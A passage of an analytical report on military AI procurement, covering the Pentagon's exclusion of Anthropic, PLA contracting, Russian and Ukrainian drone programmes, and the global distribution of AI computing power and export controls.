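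The favourable evidence is even more limited. Anthropic testified that its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. Hegseth's praise is more persuasive because he told the company in February 2026 that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" while threatening to blacklist the company.

### Who sets the limits

That threat came out of talks that began in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to remove most of the remaining restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

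Dario Amodei, its chief executive, gave a different reason for each. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. Better models could one day remove the first objection but not the second. A lawful-use clause can't resolve the second either, because the complaint is about what the law permits.

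Pentagon officials objected mainly to a company having a say at all. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, argued that one private company can't be in charge of the military's rules and policies. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits, which would be a serious handicap in a fast-moving operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank sympathetic to the administration, argues that a supplier of critical systems creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the two purposes. The practical stakes were therefore small in the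 short run, and the dispute was mostly about who decides how the military may use Claude.

Michael also charged that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war, but the evidence before Lin contradicted this. Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and it can't see the military's prompts. Its two limits existed only in the contract. This rules out remote sabotage, but the objection to a supplier's veto remains, because a government that keeps its promises must still follow a contract that nobody can enforce technically.

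On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened either to designate it a supply-chain risk, shutting it out of defence work, or to have the government use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Compulsion would have been a step towards military direction of a frontier laboratory. Anthropic refused, and the administration chose to exclude it. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, with six months for the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, and he formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The next morning Michael was still negotiating, and wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

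### Divided courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two laws. In California, Judge Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also held that the first law, which covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage military systems, did not apply to Anthropic. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose penalties on this scale.

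In the latest ruling, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted 2–1 on 25 September to uphold the exclusion under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that using Claude posed a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that both judges in the majority had raised concerns at a hearing in May. Gregory Katsas worried the model might not work as the government wanted, and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

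Every large language model is hard to predict, so the black-box argument alone would apply to all of them. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals. Anthropic differed in that officials said they no longer trusted it. An army has good reason to want suppliers it can trust, and judges are poorly placed to decide whom it should trust during a war. But if distrust is enough and criticism can justify it, any supplier that argues with the Pentagon in public is at risk. In its request for a rehearing on 13 October, Anthropic said that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

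The request was still pending on 20 November, and the exclusion remains in force in the meantime. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small number of cases on which to base a forecast.

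### The cost of changing supplier

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, but removing Claude from military systems would take longer. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave all its departments 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products.

It is unclear whether they met it. In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote that the military was relying more on OpenAI but still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, and that outsiders could not tell whether it had an adequate replacement. But the reports they cite for the struggle date from March, so these are better evidence of how the removal began than of its current state.

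If replacing a supplier delayed all of the military's AI by six months, the market path would overtake 15 months later in the crossover model. The actual effect is presumably much smaller, because the Pentagon kept using Claude during the changeover and OpenAI already had a contract. But the exclusion may also lower the quality of the military's AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index of general benchmarks in December 2026, so most of the US military is denied the highest-scoring public model.

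A state laboratory could not have refused in the same way, which is an argument for military direction. Competition between private suppliers also provides some protection against a refusal. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and NSPM-11 requires agencies to use several. But each supplier has to go through security approval and testing, and its models have to work with Maven and the other systems. Toh and Mullins prefer a middle course, in which the government keeps buying commercial AI but rebuilds its own ability to run the data systems behind it. They accept that this would be less efficient at first.

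### Military demand and consumer products

Military buying may also change what firms make for other customers. In *Valley of Death* (2026), Sharon Weinberger argues that commercial technology companies and the weapons industry have transformed each other. According to a review in *Reason*, she describes entrepreneurs who plan their businesses around securing public contracts, and investors who say they provide "patriotic capital". Her clearest example is the venture capitalist quoted in the first section, whose drone companies now sell mainly to the military.

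Lackey cites a report that 2025 was a record year for funding of defence technology start-ups. Since these firms receive under 1% of contract dollars, investors must be betting mostly on future orders. Acemoglu's model of directed research would predict this if investors expect the military market to grow. A shift away from consumers can therefore begin well before the Pentagon spends much, and it could reverse if the orders don't arrive.

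In the case of the frontier laboratories, Weinberger is more concerned about consumer technology being turned to military purposes. She thinks the most likely military use of AI models is identifying targets, and points out that companies trained and refined some of these models on data from people asking about their health or marriages.

A firm's dependence on military customers also affects its bargaining position. Anthropic told the appeals court that the Pentagon's action might cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It could take that risk because most of its customers were civilians, whereas a drone maker that earned 90% of its revenue from the military could hardly have done the same.

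## Military AI under stronger state direction: China, Russia and Ukraine

Chinese and Russian companies have much less room than Anthropic had to refuse their governments, so one might expect those countries' armed forces to start using AI sooner. US agencies began using Claude in 2024 without waiting for a new law, so a 2026 Cipher Brief article is wrong to claim that the United States would have to pass a bill before it could put its technology companies to work for its military. The article also claims that China could do this tomorrow, which is harder to check because the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, reveals little about what it uses.

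### Military-civil fusion

China's leaders have tried to connect the civilian and military economies since at least 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to also produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence policy. Military-civil fusion gives more weight than earlier efforts did to bringing technology from civilian firms and universities into the PLA. Officials also want more competition in an arms industry with a reputation for inefficiency, and have changed procurement rules so that civilian firms can bid more easily. This part of the policy tries to bring market competition into a state system rather than order companies to work for the army.

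The best public evidence on how this works comes from contract notices. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. "AI-related" here covers anything that supports AI or autonomous systems, including language models, logistics software and virtual reality platforms. The study sorts the 338 organisations that won at least two of these contracts into state-owned companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that don't report any state ownership.

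| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Total value, where published | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | about 410 (inferred from the averages) | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Nontraditional vendors won nearly half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the money. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won the most contracts, 92, just ahead of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radars and other military electronics, with 90. iFlytek Digital was the only nontraditional vendor to win 20 or more, and its work for the PLA included a speech-processing and translation system. The line between traditional and nontraditional vendors is blurred, however. Until 2021 iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech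 recognition company with a key role in state surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet, and iFlytek executives were behind the group that took it over.

McFaul and colleagues see signs of real competition because nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they bid for, about the same as state-owned companies (63%). This evidence is weak because the percentages cover only organisations that won at least twice, and each notice names only the three most competitive bidders. The figures would therefore miss private firms that lose a few times and give up, even if most do.

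The PLA published 1,249 AI-related notices between May and December 2024, up 20% from 1,039 in the same months of 2023 (McFaul and colleagues give 16%, which doesn't match their own counts). The value of the contracts rose by 12.5%. But the whole collection totals only $535.5 million over two years, while the PLA spends several hundred billion dollars a year. The collection leaves out classified contracts, and about a quarter of the notices list no price, so it is a better guide to who sells AI to the PLA than to how much the PLA buys.

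### What the PLA asks for, and how soon

Requests for proposals, in which the PLA tells companies what it wants, contain more detail than award notices. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, none of which was for a major weapon. Many were for software to help commanders make decisions, which the PLA values partly because it sees weaknesses in its own officers. Others were for tools to detect American ships and submarines, or to make and spot deepfakes. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

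Most of the requests had small budgets and short timetables, often three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues interpret as a sign of rapid experimentation. These timetables aren't comparable with the 18 months Anthropic waited for its top-secret clearance, because they are advertised deadlines, probably for prototypes, while the 18 months is the time a security check actually took. The requests are also very specific about what the PLA wants. In the US Air Force, small firms that won contracts for specified products gained little except more contracts of the same kind, so a large number of such requests doesn't mean the PLA is putting many new products into service.

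The closest thing to evidence of use concerns DeepSeek, whose open-weight models the PLA can run without permission. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that private firms lead in supplying DeepSeek-based tools to the PLA, and that some trials have begun. Another analysis, cited by The Cipher Brief, places DeepSeek in the PLA's medical system. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. If the trials started later that year, as seems likely, the PLA began testing it within a year. The Pentagon probably needs one to two years to bring in a new supplier, but that estimate covers the full time until operational use, and a hospital trial is much easier.

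DeepSeek is also a poor example of state direction. A private company built the models for general use, and the PLA adapted them afterwards. In this case the PLA depended on market allocation much as the Pentagon does, though it could download the models for free instead of contracting with a supplier that could object.

State direction may slow the PLA down. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, analysed several hundred PLA tenders from 2025. He told Reuters (2025) that the PLA was increasingly using contractors who claim to rely entirely on Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips. Reuters could not confirm this. If he is right, Chinese officials are accepting a narrower choice of chips to protect against American export controls.

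None of these documents shows whether a product arrived, whether it worked or whether soldiers use it. The PLA wrote the requests to attract bidders. They are no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check how Probasco and colleagues read them. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so there have been few operations in which to observe the PLA's adoption lag.

### The tenfold budget claim

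Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee on 18 July 2023 that China's People's Liberation Army was spending 1% to 2% of its budget on AI, while the Pentagon was spending 0.1% to 0.2%, Defense One (2023) reported. Scale AI sold its services to the US military, and Wang was asking Congress to spend more on AI. Many people believe that China's share is ten times as large, and Representative Ro Khanna had already said at the same hearing that it was almost that, according to the record in the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024). Asia Times later repeated Wang's percentages, citing Defense One.

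The figures most likely originate in an earlier CSET study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), *Harnessed Lightning*, since its numbers reproduce both halves of the claim. Fedasiuk and colleagues examined 18,354 public equipment contracts from 2020 and classed 343 of them, or 1.9%, as related to AI. Equipment takes up about 41% of China's official defence budget of $209 billion, so they estimated AI spending as

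0.019 × 0.41 × $209 billion ≈ $1.6 billion a year.

The ceiling of $2.7 billion comes from previous CSET work. The lower figure and this ceiling are 0.8% and 1.3% of the Chinese defence budget. The cited estimates for the United States in 2020 are $0.8–1.3 billion, or 0.1% to 0.2% of a defence budget of a little over $700 billion.

The 1.9% is a share of the number of contracts, which may differ greatly from the share of money. Only 205 of the AI contracts gave a price. These averaged $240,000, or about $49 million in total, so nearly all of the $1.6 billion is extrapolation. Fedasiuk and colleagues call this estimate a minimum because it misses secret projects and much research. But it could also be too high, because the equipment budget pays for warships and missiles, and a typical AI contract is probably much smaller than a contract for those.

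The comparison is also inconsistent about which drones it counts. About 35% of the Chinese contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft, while the American figure leaves out another $1.7–3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. The table shows how much this affects the comparison. Its last row assumes that vehicles made up the same share of Chinese spending as of contracts.

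| How vehicles are counted | China | United States | China's share as a multiple of the US share, at the midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the Chinese figure only | 0.8–1.3% | 0.1–0.2% | 7 |
| In both figures | 0.8–1.3% | 0.4–0.7% | 2 |
| In neither figure | 0.5–0.8% | 0.1–0.2% | 4.5 |

Even an accurate ratio of budget shares wouldn't show which military had more AI, because the American budget was more than three times as large. CSET judged that, in dollars, Chinese military spending on AI was "roughly equivalent" to American spending. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2021) gave the same estimate, in the low billions of dollars a year for each country. The warning about a tenfold gap came from dividing these similar amounts by very different budgets.

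The American half of the claim is now out of date as well. The 2026 budget request was the first to give autonomy its own section, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. The $13.4 billion in that section equals about 1.3% of that year's enacted defence budget. According to the Department of War, the Pentagon's 2027 request for AI and joint command networks was $58.5 billion. Of that, $46.0 billion depends on a separate bill, as does another $2.9 billion for AI, mostly for classified work on deterrence. Without those two sums, at least $9.6 billion would remain, or 0.9% of the base budget request. That share includes command networks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 2020 estimates, but it is several times the share that Wang quoted.

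We can't calculate a new percentage for China because the award notices from 2023 and 2024 are too incomplete. The PLA's share may also have risen, perhaps by a lot, so the current ratio is unknown.

### Russia's robots and imported chips

The Russian state has strongly directed its arms industry for decades, and since 2022 the country has also been fighting a large war under heavy sanctions. Before the war, its best-known military robot was the Uran-9, a small tank that soldiers controlled by radio. The army tried it in Syria in 2018, where operators repeatedly lost contact with it, and Russian military researchers later acknowledged serious faults. The Uran-9 did not become a common weapon in Ukraine.

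Small attack drones have been far more useful to Russia. ZALA, a company in the Kalashnikov group, makes the Lancet, a drone that flies into its target and explodes. Ukrainian specialists who took captured Lancets apart found Jetson modules, small computers that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and cameras. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a newer Russian drone, the V2U, which it believed could find targets with AI. The V2U carried a Chinese minicomputer built around a more recent Jetson module.

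This dependence goes well beyond AI. In 2022 RUSI, a London defence think tank, reported at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component in 27 Russian military systems. Ukraine has an interest in publicising such finds because it wants stricter sanctions, but a chip in a captured drone is good physical evidence that Russia uses foreign parts. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because finding a suitable computer doesn't show how often the software chose a target or whether it chose correctly.

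The Russian state could order factories to build more drones, but they couldn't make competitive AI chips. Russia obtained these chips, which foreign companies had developed for civilian customers, through intermediaries despite the sanctions. Its programmes therefore combined state decisions about weapons with components developed under market allocation abroad. The state did not make all the decisions about weapons either, since volunteer groups and small workshops built many of Russia's cheaper drones.

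### Ukraine's marketplace

In Ukraine, the state pays for most equipment and decides which results to reward, but many private manufacturers compete to supply it. Since 1 August 2025, fighting units have been able to choose much of their own equipment through Brave1 Market, an online marketplace run by the government's defence technology agency. The Ministry of Defence's *Troops have placed $1 billion in orders* describes this as bringing market mechanisms into a closed state supply system.

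Ukrainian military units earn ePoints, which they can spend on drones, ground robots or electronic warfare equipment. After a drone crew hits a Russian target, its unit records the hit in DELTA, the armed forces' digital map of the battlefield, and receives points once officials confirm it. Units also earn points for reconnaissance, carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded. When a unit spends its points, the state pays the manufacturer and a supply system called DOT-Chain Defence handles the delivery, according to UNITED24 Media.

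The catalogue had just over 150 models at the start, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Brave1 Market*, and more than 1,100 items a year later. Only verified personnel in DELTA can see the most sensitive products. A unit can also use its own money to buy directly from a maker, including products the state has not yet formally approved for supply, according to Ukrinform's *Brave1 Market, a marketplace of the latest technologies for the Ukrainian military*. Units can also spend points on components, so a crew can adapt a drone itself.

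The theory section described a drone crew with useful local knowledge but no money to bid with. Ukraine's scheme gives such a crew points that work almost like money. If a new kind of Russian jamming makes one drone model useless, crews can stop ordering it, and its maker finds out from falling sales. But officials set how many points each kind of target earns, so the points reflect headquarters' priorities. A unit that is short of drones may also struggle to earn the points it needs to get more.

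### How fast the equipment arrives

The 3rd Assault Brigade received the first order six days after placing it. *Military units have ordered drones worth over UAH 1 billion* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2025) gave an average delivery time of 10 days as of 25 August. The scheme had then been running for less than four weeks, and just over a quarter of the equipment by value had arrived. Any order that would take two months could not yet have affected the average, so the true average is probably longer.

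Later figures support this. Units ordered 240,000 drones in six months and received more than 160,000, according to ArmyInform's *Troops Have Ordered 240,000 Drones Using Combat Points Through Brave1 Market* (2026). That left up to 80,000 undelivered, or about two months' orders at the average rate of 40,000 a month. This suggests that a typical wait was closer to two months than to 10 days, though it could have been shorter if units had placed unusually large orders just before the count.

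By the end of the first year, more than 400 units had placed orders worth $1 billion for around 500,000 items, an average of about $2,000 each. The Ministry of Defence's announcement describes these items as received, but its earlier *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* describes a similar number as ordered, so some may not have been delivered. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026) reports that 95% of drone units have joined the scheme.

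All these delivery times start when a unit places an order. The time from idea to front line also includes designing the product, testing it and setting up production, which can easily take longer than delivery. Through Brave1, makers can deal directly with the soldiers who use their products and can sell to some units before getting formal approval. This probably shortens some of those steps, but the delivery figures don't measure by how much.

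Official results need similar care. Ukraine's president said that drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025 and that the records of these strikes are used to award points. Video evidence makes the count more reliable than most wartime claims, but units benefit from every confirmed hit, and a strike doesn't always destroy its target.

### AI guidance of drones

Brave1's figures mostly cover drones, many of which contain little or no AI. AI guidance is most useful in the last few hundred metres of an attack, where jamming or terrain often cuts the pilot's radio link. The pilot marks the target on a screen, and software then follows it through the drone's camera and steers towards it without further instructions. This requires image recognition that can run on a small, cheap computer, so progress in large language models makes little difference.

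Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a hit would take about seven drones without the software and fewer than one and a half with it. Even if the software doubled the price of a drone, each hit would cost much less. These figures are estimates from wartime experience, not from a controlled comparison of similar crews attacking similar targets with and without the software. Units may save their best equipment for their best pilots, which would make the software look more effective than it is.

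### Direction, war and competition

Ukraine has many competing suppliers and is fighting for its survival, so its speed could come from either competition or the war. Russia is also at war, but has more state control and probably less competition. China has strong state direction but is not at war. A simple comparison of so few countries can't separate these influences, much as a study of two countries couldn't show what had put them at the AI frontier. Changes within one country are more informative.

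The Russian state controlled most of the country's arms industry both before and after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. It spent years on robots that did not become common weapons, then put large numbers of attack drones into use within a few years of the invasion. Since state direction was present throughout, wartime pressure better explains the change. The American wartime research office also got results into use much faster than the peacetime programmes that followed. But small computers became cheaper and better between 2018 and 2025, so some of the improvement might have come without a war.

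Competition probably helped in Ukraine, because the points scheme lets soldiers abandon a bad product quickly, but the size of the effect is unknown. The published delivery times all date from after the scheme began in August 2025. Earlier figures would allow a test, because the full-scale war had by then lasted more than three years and a sudden fall in waiting times that month would have been hard to attribute to the war. A fair test would also need to follow the units that joined late, since the first to join may have been the best organised.

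State direction has the least evidence in its favour. China's short deadlines cover only prototype work, so they don't establish the half-year lag that the crossover model assumed for state-directed AI. If the true lag were a year and a half, the market path would overtake after 3.9 years instead of 5.4. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them faster and has better access to operational data. Ukraine has gained that data in combat, and the PLA can't get the same experience by placing more contracts.

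## How each way spreads AI capability between countries

Ukraine and Russia both put AI into drones using small computers that foreign firms designed for civilian customers, though neither country has a company at the AI frontier. Owning frontier systems, being able to use them and being able to turn them into military power are separate, and a country can manage one without the others. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), while the United States and China control most of the infrastructure it runs on.

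Even ownership is ambiguous, because a company may produce in a different country from its head office. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but production in Switzerland to only one. It links Vietnamese companies to one position and production in Vietnam to four. Neither a head office nor a factory is enough to give the local government control.

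### How markets spread capability

A frontier model costs a great deal to build but little to supply to one more customer, so its developer has good reason to sell it abroad. Cloud computing makes this easy, because a hospital in Lisbon can rent the same model as one in Boston without owning any AI chips. US export controls generally let even Chinese customers rent AI chips in data centres outside China, subject to checks on who they are and what they do, as Epoch AI notes.

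Published research spreads know-how for free. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and laboratories everywhere built on it. An open-weight model is even more useful to a country without a frontier laboratory, because the country gets a finished product that is a few months behind the best closed models and that the developer can't take back.

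Staff who change jobs take unpublished methods with them, but they often move to where there is more money. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, describes promising European start-ups moving to the United States and the Gulf to find capital. She also reports that in 2026, for the first time, more technology workers left the United States for Europe than moved the other way, but she gives no source.

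Data centres could spread too. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models trade in computing power among 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12–20%, because most of the cost is hardware with a world price. Buyers' trust in a country's laws and politics therefore matters more than cheap electricity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts more weight on speed, estimating that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre over $500 million during its life, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. In the paper's ranking of countries, India would rise from fifth to second if it could get data centres running a year sooner. A middle-sized country can try to attract data centres by speeding up their development, though American companies would own many of the computers.

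### Who owns the computing power

The cost of frontier systems hinders this spread. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI computer systems from 2019 to 2025 and shows that the hardware cost of the leading systems nearly doubled every year. Summit, the US government machine that led in 2019, cost about $200 million, while Colossus, which the AI company xAI was running in March 2025, cost about $7 billion.

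Few governments kept up with companies in AI computing power. Companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in the data in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest had mixed ownership or funding. The data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and probably miss more company systems than government ones, so the true private share may be higher. Ownership is also a poor guide to who paid. In China, government bodies may have supplied more than half of the money for AI investment in 2025.

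Pilz and colleagues estimate that about 75% of the computing power is located in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of five to one. They also describe the American lead as almost nine to one, but their totals, equivalent to 850,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States and 110,000 in China, give a ratio of nearly eight to one. The percentages give a lower ratio because they are based on the chips' speed at a different numerical precision.

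Newer estimates put China's share lower. The 10% or so of AI computing power since 2022 that has ended up in China includes the chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In terms of ownership, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%, leaving out smuggled chips and rented computing. With those included, China has access to about an eighth of the world's computing power, by the estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

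| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Location of known AI supercomputers, March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
| Location of AI computing power added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Ownership of AI chips, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% |
| Access, including smuggled and rented chips | no estimate | about 12.5% |

China can therefore use more than twice as much computing power as its companies have openly bought. Other countries own very little. The European Union's systems in the 2025 data were equivalent to 50,000 H100 chips, one-seventeenth of the American total. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one Indiana site that Amazon runs for Anthropic.

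### What military direction withholds and shares

An army that pays for research usually wants to keep the results from its rivals. Some benefits still reach other countries, since defence research in one rich country tends to increase private research in others, but most of the countries studied were friendly to each other.

Export controls apply the same defence motive to products that the state did not pay for. Nvidia designs and prices its chips for the market, but since 2022 the US government has decided which ones Chinese customers may buy, largely because it fears the chips would help China's armed forces. Its decisions have changed over time, and sales also depend on the Chinese government. Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200 chips for China by early March 2026, according to IFP, a Washington think tank, but then reportedly stopped because Beijing had not yet approved the imports.

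CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, argues that chip production now limits how fast anyone can build AI data centres, and that this gives the US government more leverage. When chips are this scarce, each one that goes to China reduces the supply for other buyers.

The controls have limited China's computing power more than its ability to use AI. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and the Chinese army can download DeepSeek's models for free. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had also brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips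 smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Bego argues that controls may also narrow the gap in the long run by giving China a stronger reason to build its own chip-making machines, though she thinks reports of a Chinese breakthrough are probably exaggerated.

Military direction spreads some capability on purpose. AUKUS, a defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, includes cooperation on advanced technology, and Japan hopes to take part in that work. Arms sales spread capability to more countries. Turkey has built partnerships by exporting drones, and South Korea sells weapons in Asia, Europe and the Middle East. The buyer gets a working system without developing it, but usually depends on the seller for software updates and spare parts.

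Buying from a private company doesn't remove that dependence, because the company's government can interrupt the supply within days, even after years of sales to a foreign army. Bego recounts that in early 2025, while pressing Ukraine to sign a minerals deal, the Trump administration threatened the country's access to Starlink, a commercial satellite internet service, and asked the satellite imagery company Maxar to cut Ukraine off.

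### Chinese exports of surveillance AI

Police demand in China helped build a facial recognition industry that then sold its products abroad. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, mostly from company websites and news reports. China had the most, with 250, and the United States had 215. Chinese firms sold to 83 of the 100 largest economies, and American firms sold to 57.

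A big exporter of everything would also export a lot of surveillance AI, so the economists compared these deals with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots. For each pair of countries and each technology they estimated

trade = β₀ + β₁·China + β₂·AI + β₃·(China × AI) + controls + error,

where trade is 1 if the first country sells that technology to the second and 0 if it doesn't. β₃ measures how much more China specialises in surveillance AI than other exporters do. The estimate is 0.474, or 47 percentage points. This makes China look more exceptional than it is, because the comparison is with all other countries, most of which sell no surveillance AI to anyone. The estimate for the United States is also large, though more than 10 points smaller.

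China and the United States differ more in who buys from them. Compared with its sales of other technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies (95% interval roughly 2 to 42). American exports showed no such bias. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, and their elections tended to become less free and fair at the same time. This doesn't establish that the technology caused the decline, because a government that is cracking down may buy surveillance AI and rig elections for the same reason.

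The data leave out unannounced deals, and American firms may be more reticent about selling to dictators. Beraja and colleagues get similar results when they exclude the United States from the comparison. They know the price of only about 5% of deals, so their data show how widely the technology spreads more reliably than how much of it each country gets. The wider spread doesn't benefit everyone in the importing countries, since a government that gets better at finding protesters gains at their expense.

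### Defence spending as a way to catch up

Bego argues that the current rise in defence spending could help smaller countries catch up in AI. Military orders give local firms a dependable first customer. Engineers and investors gather around those firms, and civilian companies then benefit from the people and ideas. Countries such as Ukraine can also turn battlefield experience into products. Governments may pay a "sovereignty premium" for a less advanced domestic system because no foreign government can switch it off. If AI share prices collapsed, latecomers might also be able to buy chips and hire engineers cheaply.

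Her investment figures show rapid growth. Venture-backed defence start-ups raised $7.7 billion in the United States and Europe between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024, and all private defence investment that year exceeded $48 billion. The EU spent about €381 billion on defence, nearly twice as much as a decade earlier, and venture investment in dual-use AI there grew by around 80% in a year.

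She acknowledges that Europe's growth starts from a low base and that the United States still invests about three times as much in defence technology as the European NATO countries combined. American companies attracted 75% of the world's venture capital for AI in 2025, and EU companies 6%. She also accepts that a crash would leave fewer useful assets behind than the dot-com crash did, because AI chips lose value quickly. She calls her conclusions "inevitably speculative" and does not assess how well military AI works in battle.

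Her historical evidence is weaker than she suggests. She lists semiconductors among the technologies that came from Cold War military contracts, but private companies invented both the transistor and the integrated circuit without government money. American wartime research created lasting centres of invention, but only in counties that were already among the most inventive. Israel and South Korea, two of her main examples, have lived under military threat for decades, and other countries can't reproduce that condition with a larger budget.

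The cost of frontier hardware is a harder obstacle. If past trends continue, Pilz and colleagues expect the leading system to cost about $14 billion in mid-2026, $25 billion in mid-2027 and $200 billion in 2030. If the EU's members pooled 5% of their defence spending to buy chips, they would have about $22 billion a year. That would be enough for the leading system in 2026, about $3 billion short in 2027, and about a ninth of the price in 2030.

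A fixed budget also buys a shrinking share of the world's computing power. The AI computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. For the leading systems, performance grew 2.5 times a year and cost 1.9 times, so a dollar bought about 1.3 times as much each year. A country that starts with 5% of new computing power and never raises its budget then has, after n years,

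5% × (1.3 ÷ 2.5)ⁿ,

which is 2.6% after one year, 1.4% after two and 0.7% after three.

Renting is much cheaper than owning. Three months' use of a $14 billion system that lasts six years would cost about $0.6 billion, before electricity, buildings and the owner's profit. Several middle powers could afford that for a single training run, though they would also have to pay for researchers and failed experiments, and find a cloud company willing to free up the machine. They would also depend on a foreign supplier, which Bego's sovereign AI is meant to avoid.

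Defence spending is therefore unlikely to bring a middle power to the frontier by itself. It could still help with drone guidance or satellite analysis, which need much less computing power. Bego expects smaller countries to do better in the races to spread AI through an economy and to find uses for it than in the race to the frontier.

### Inventing and adopting

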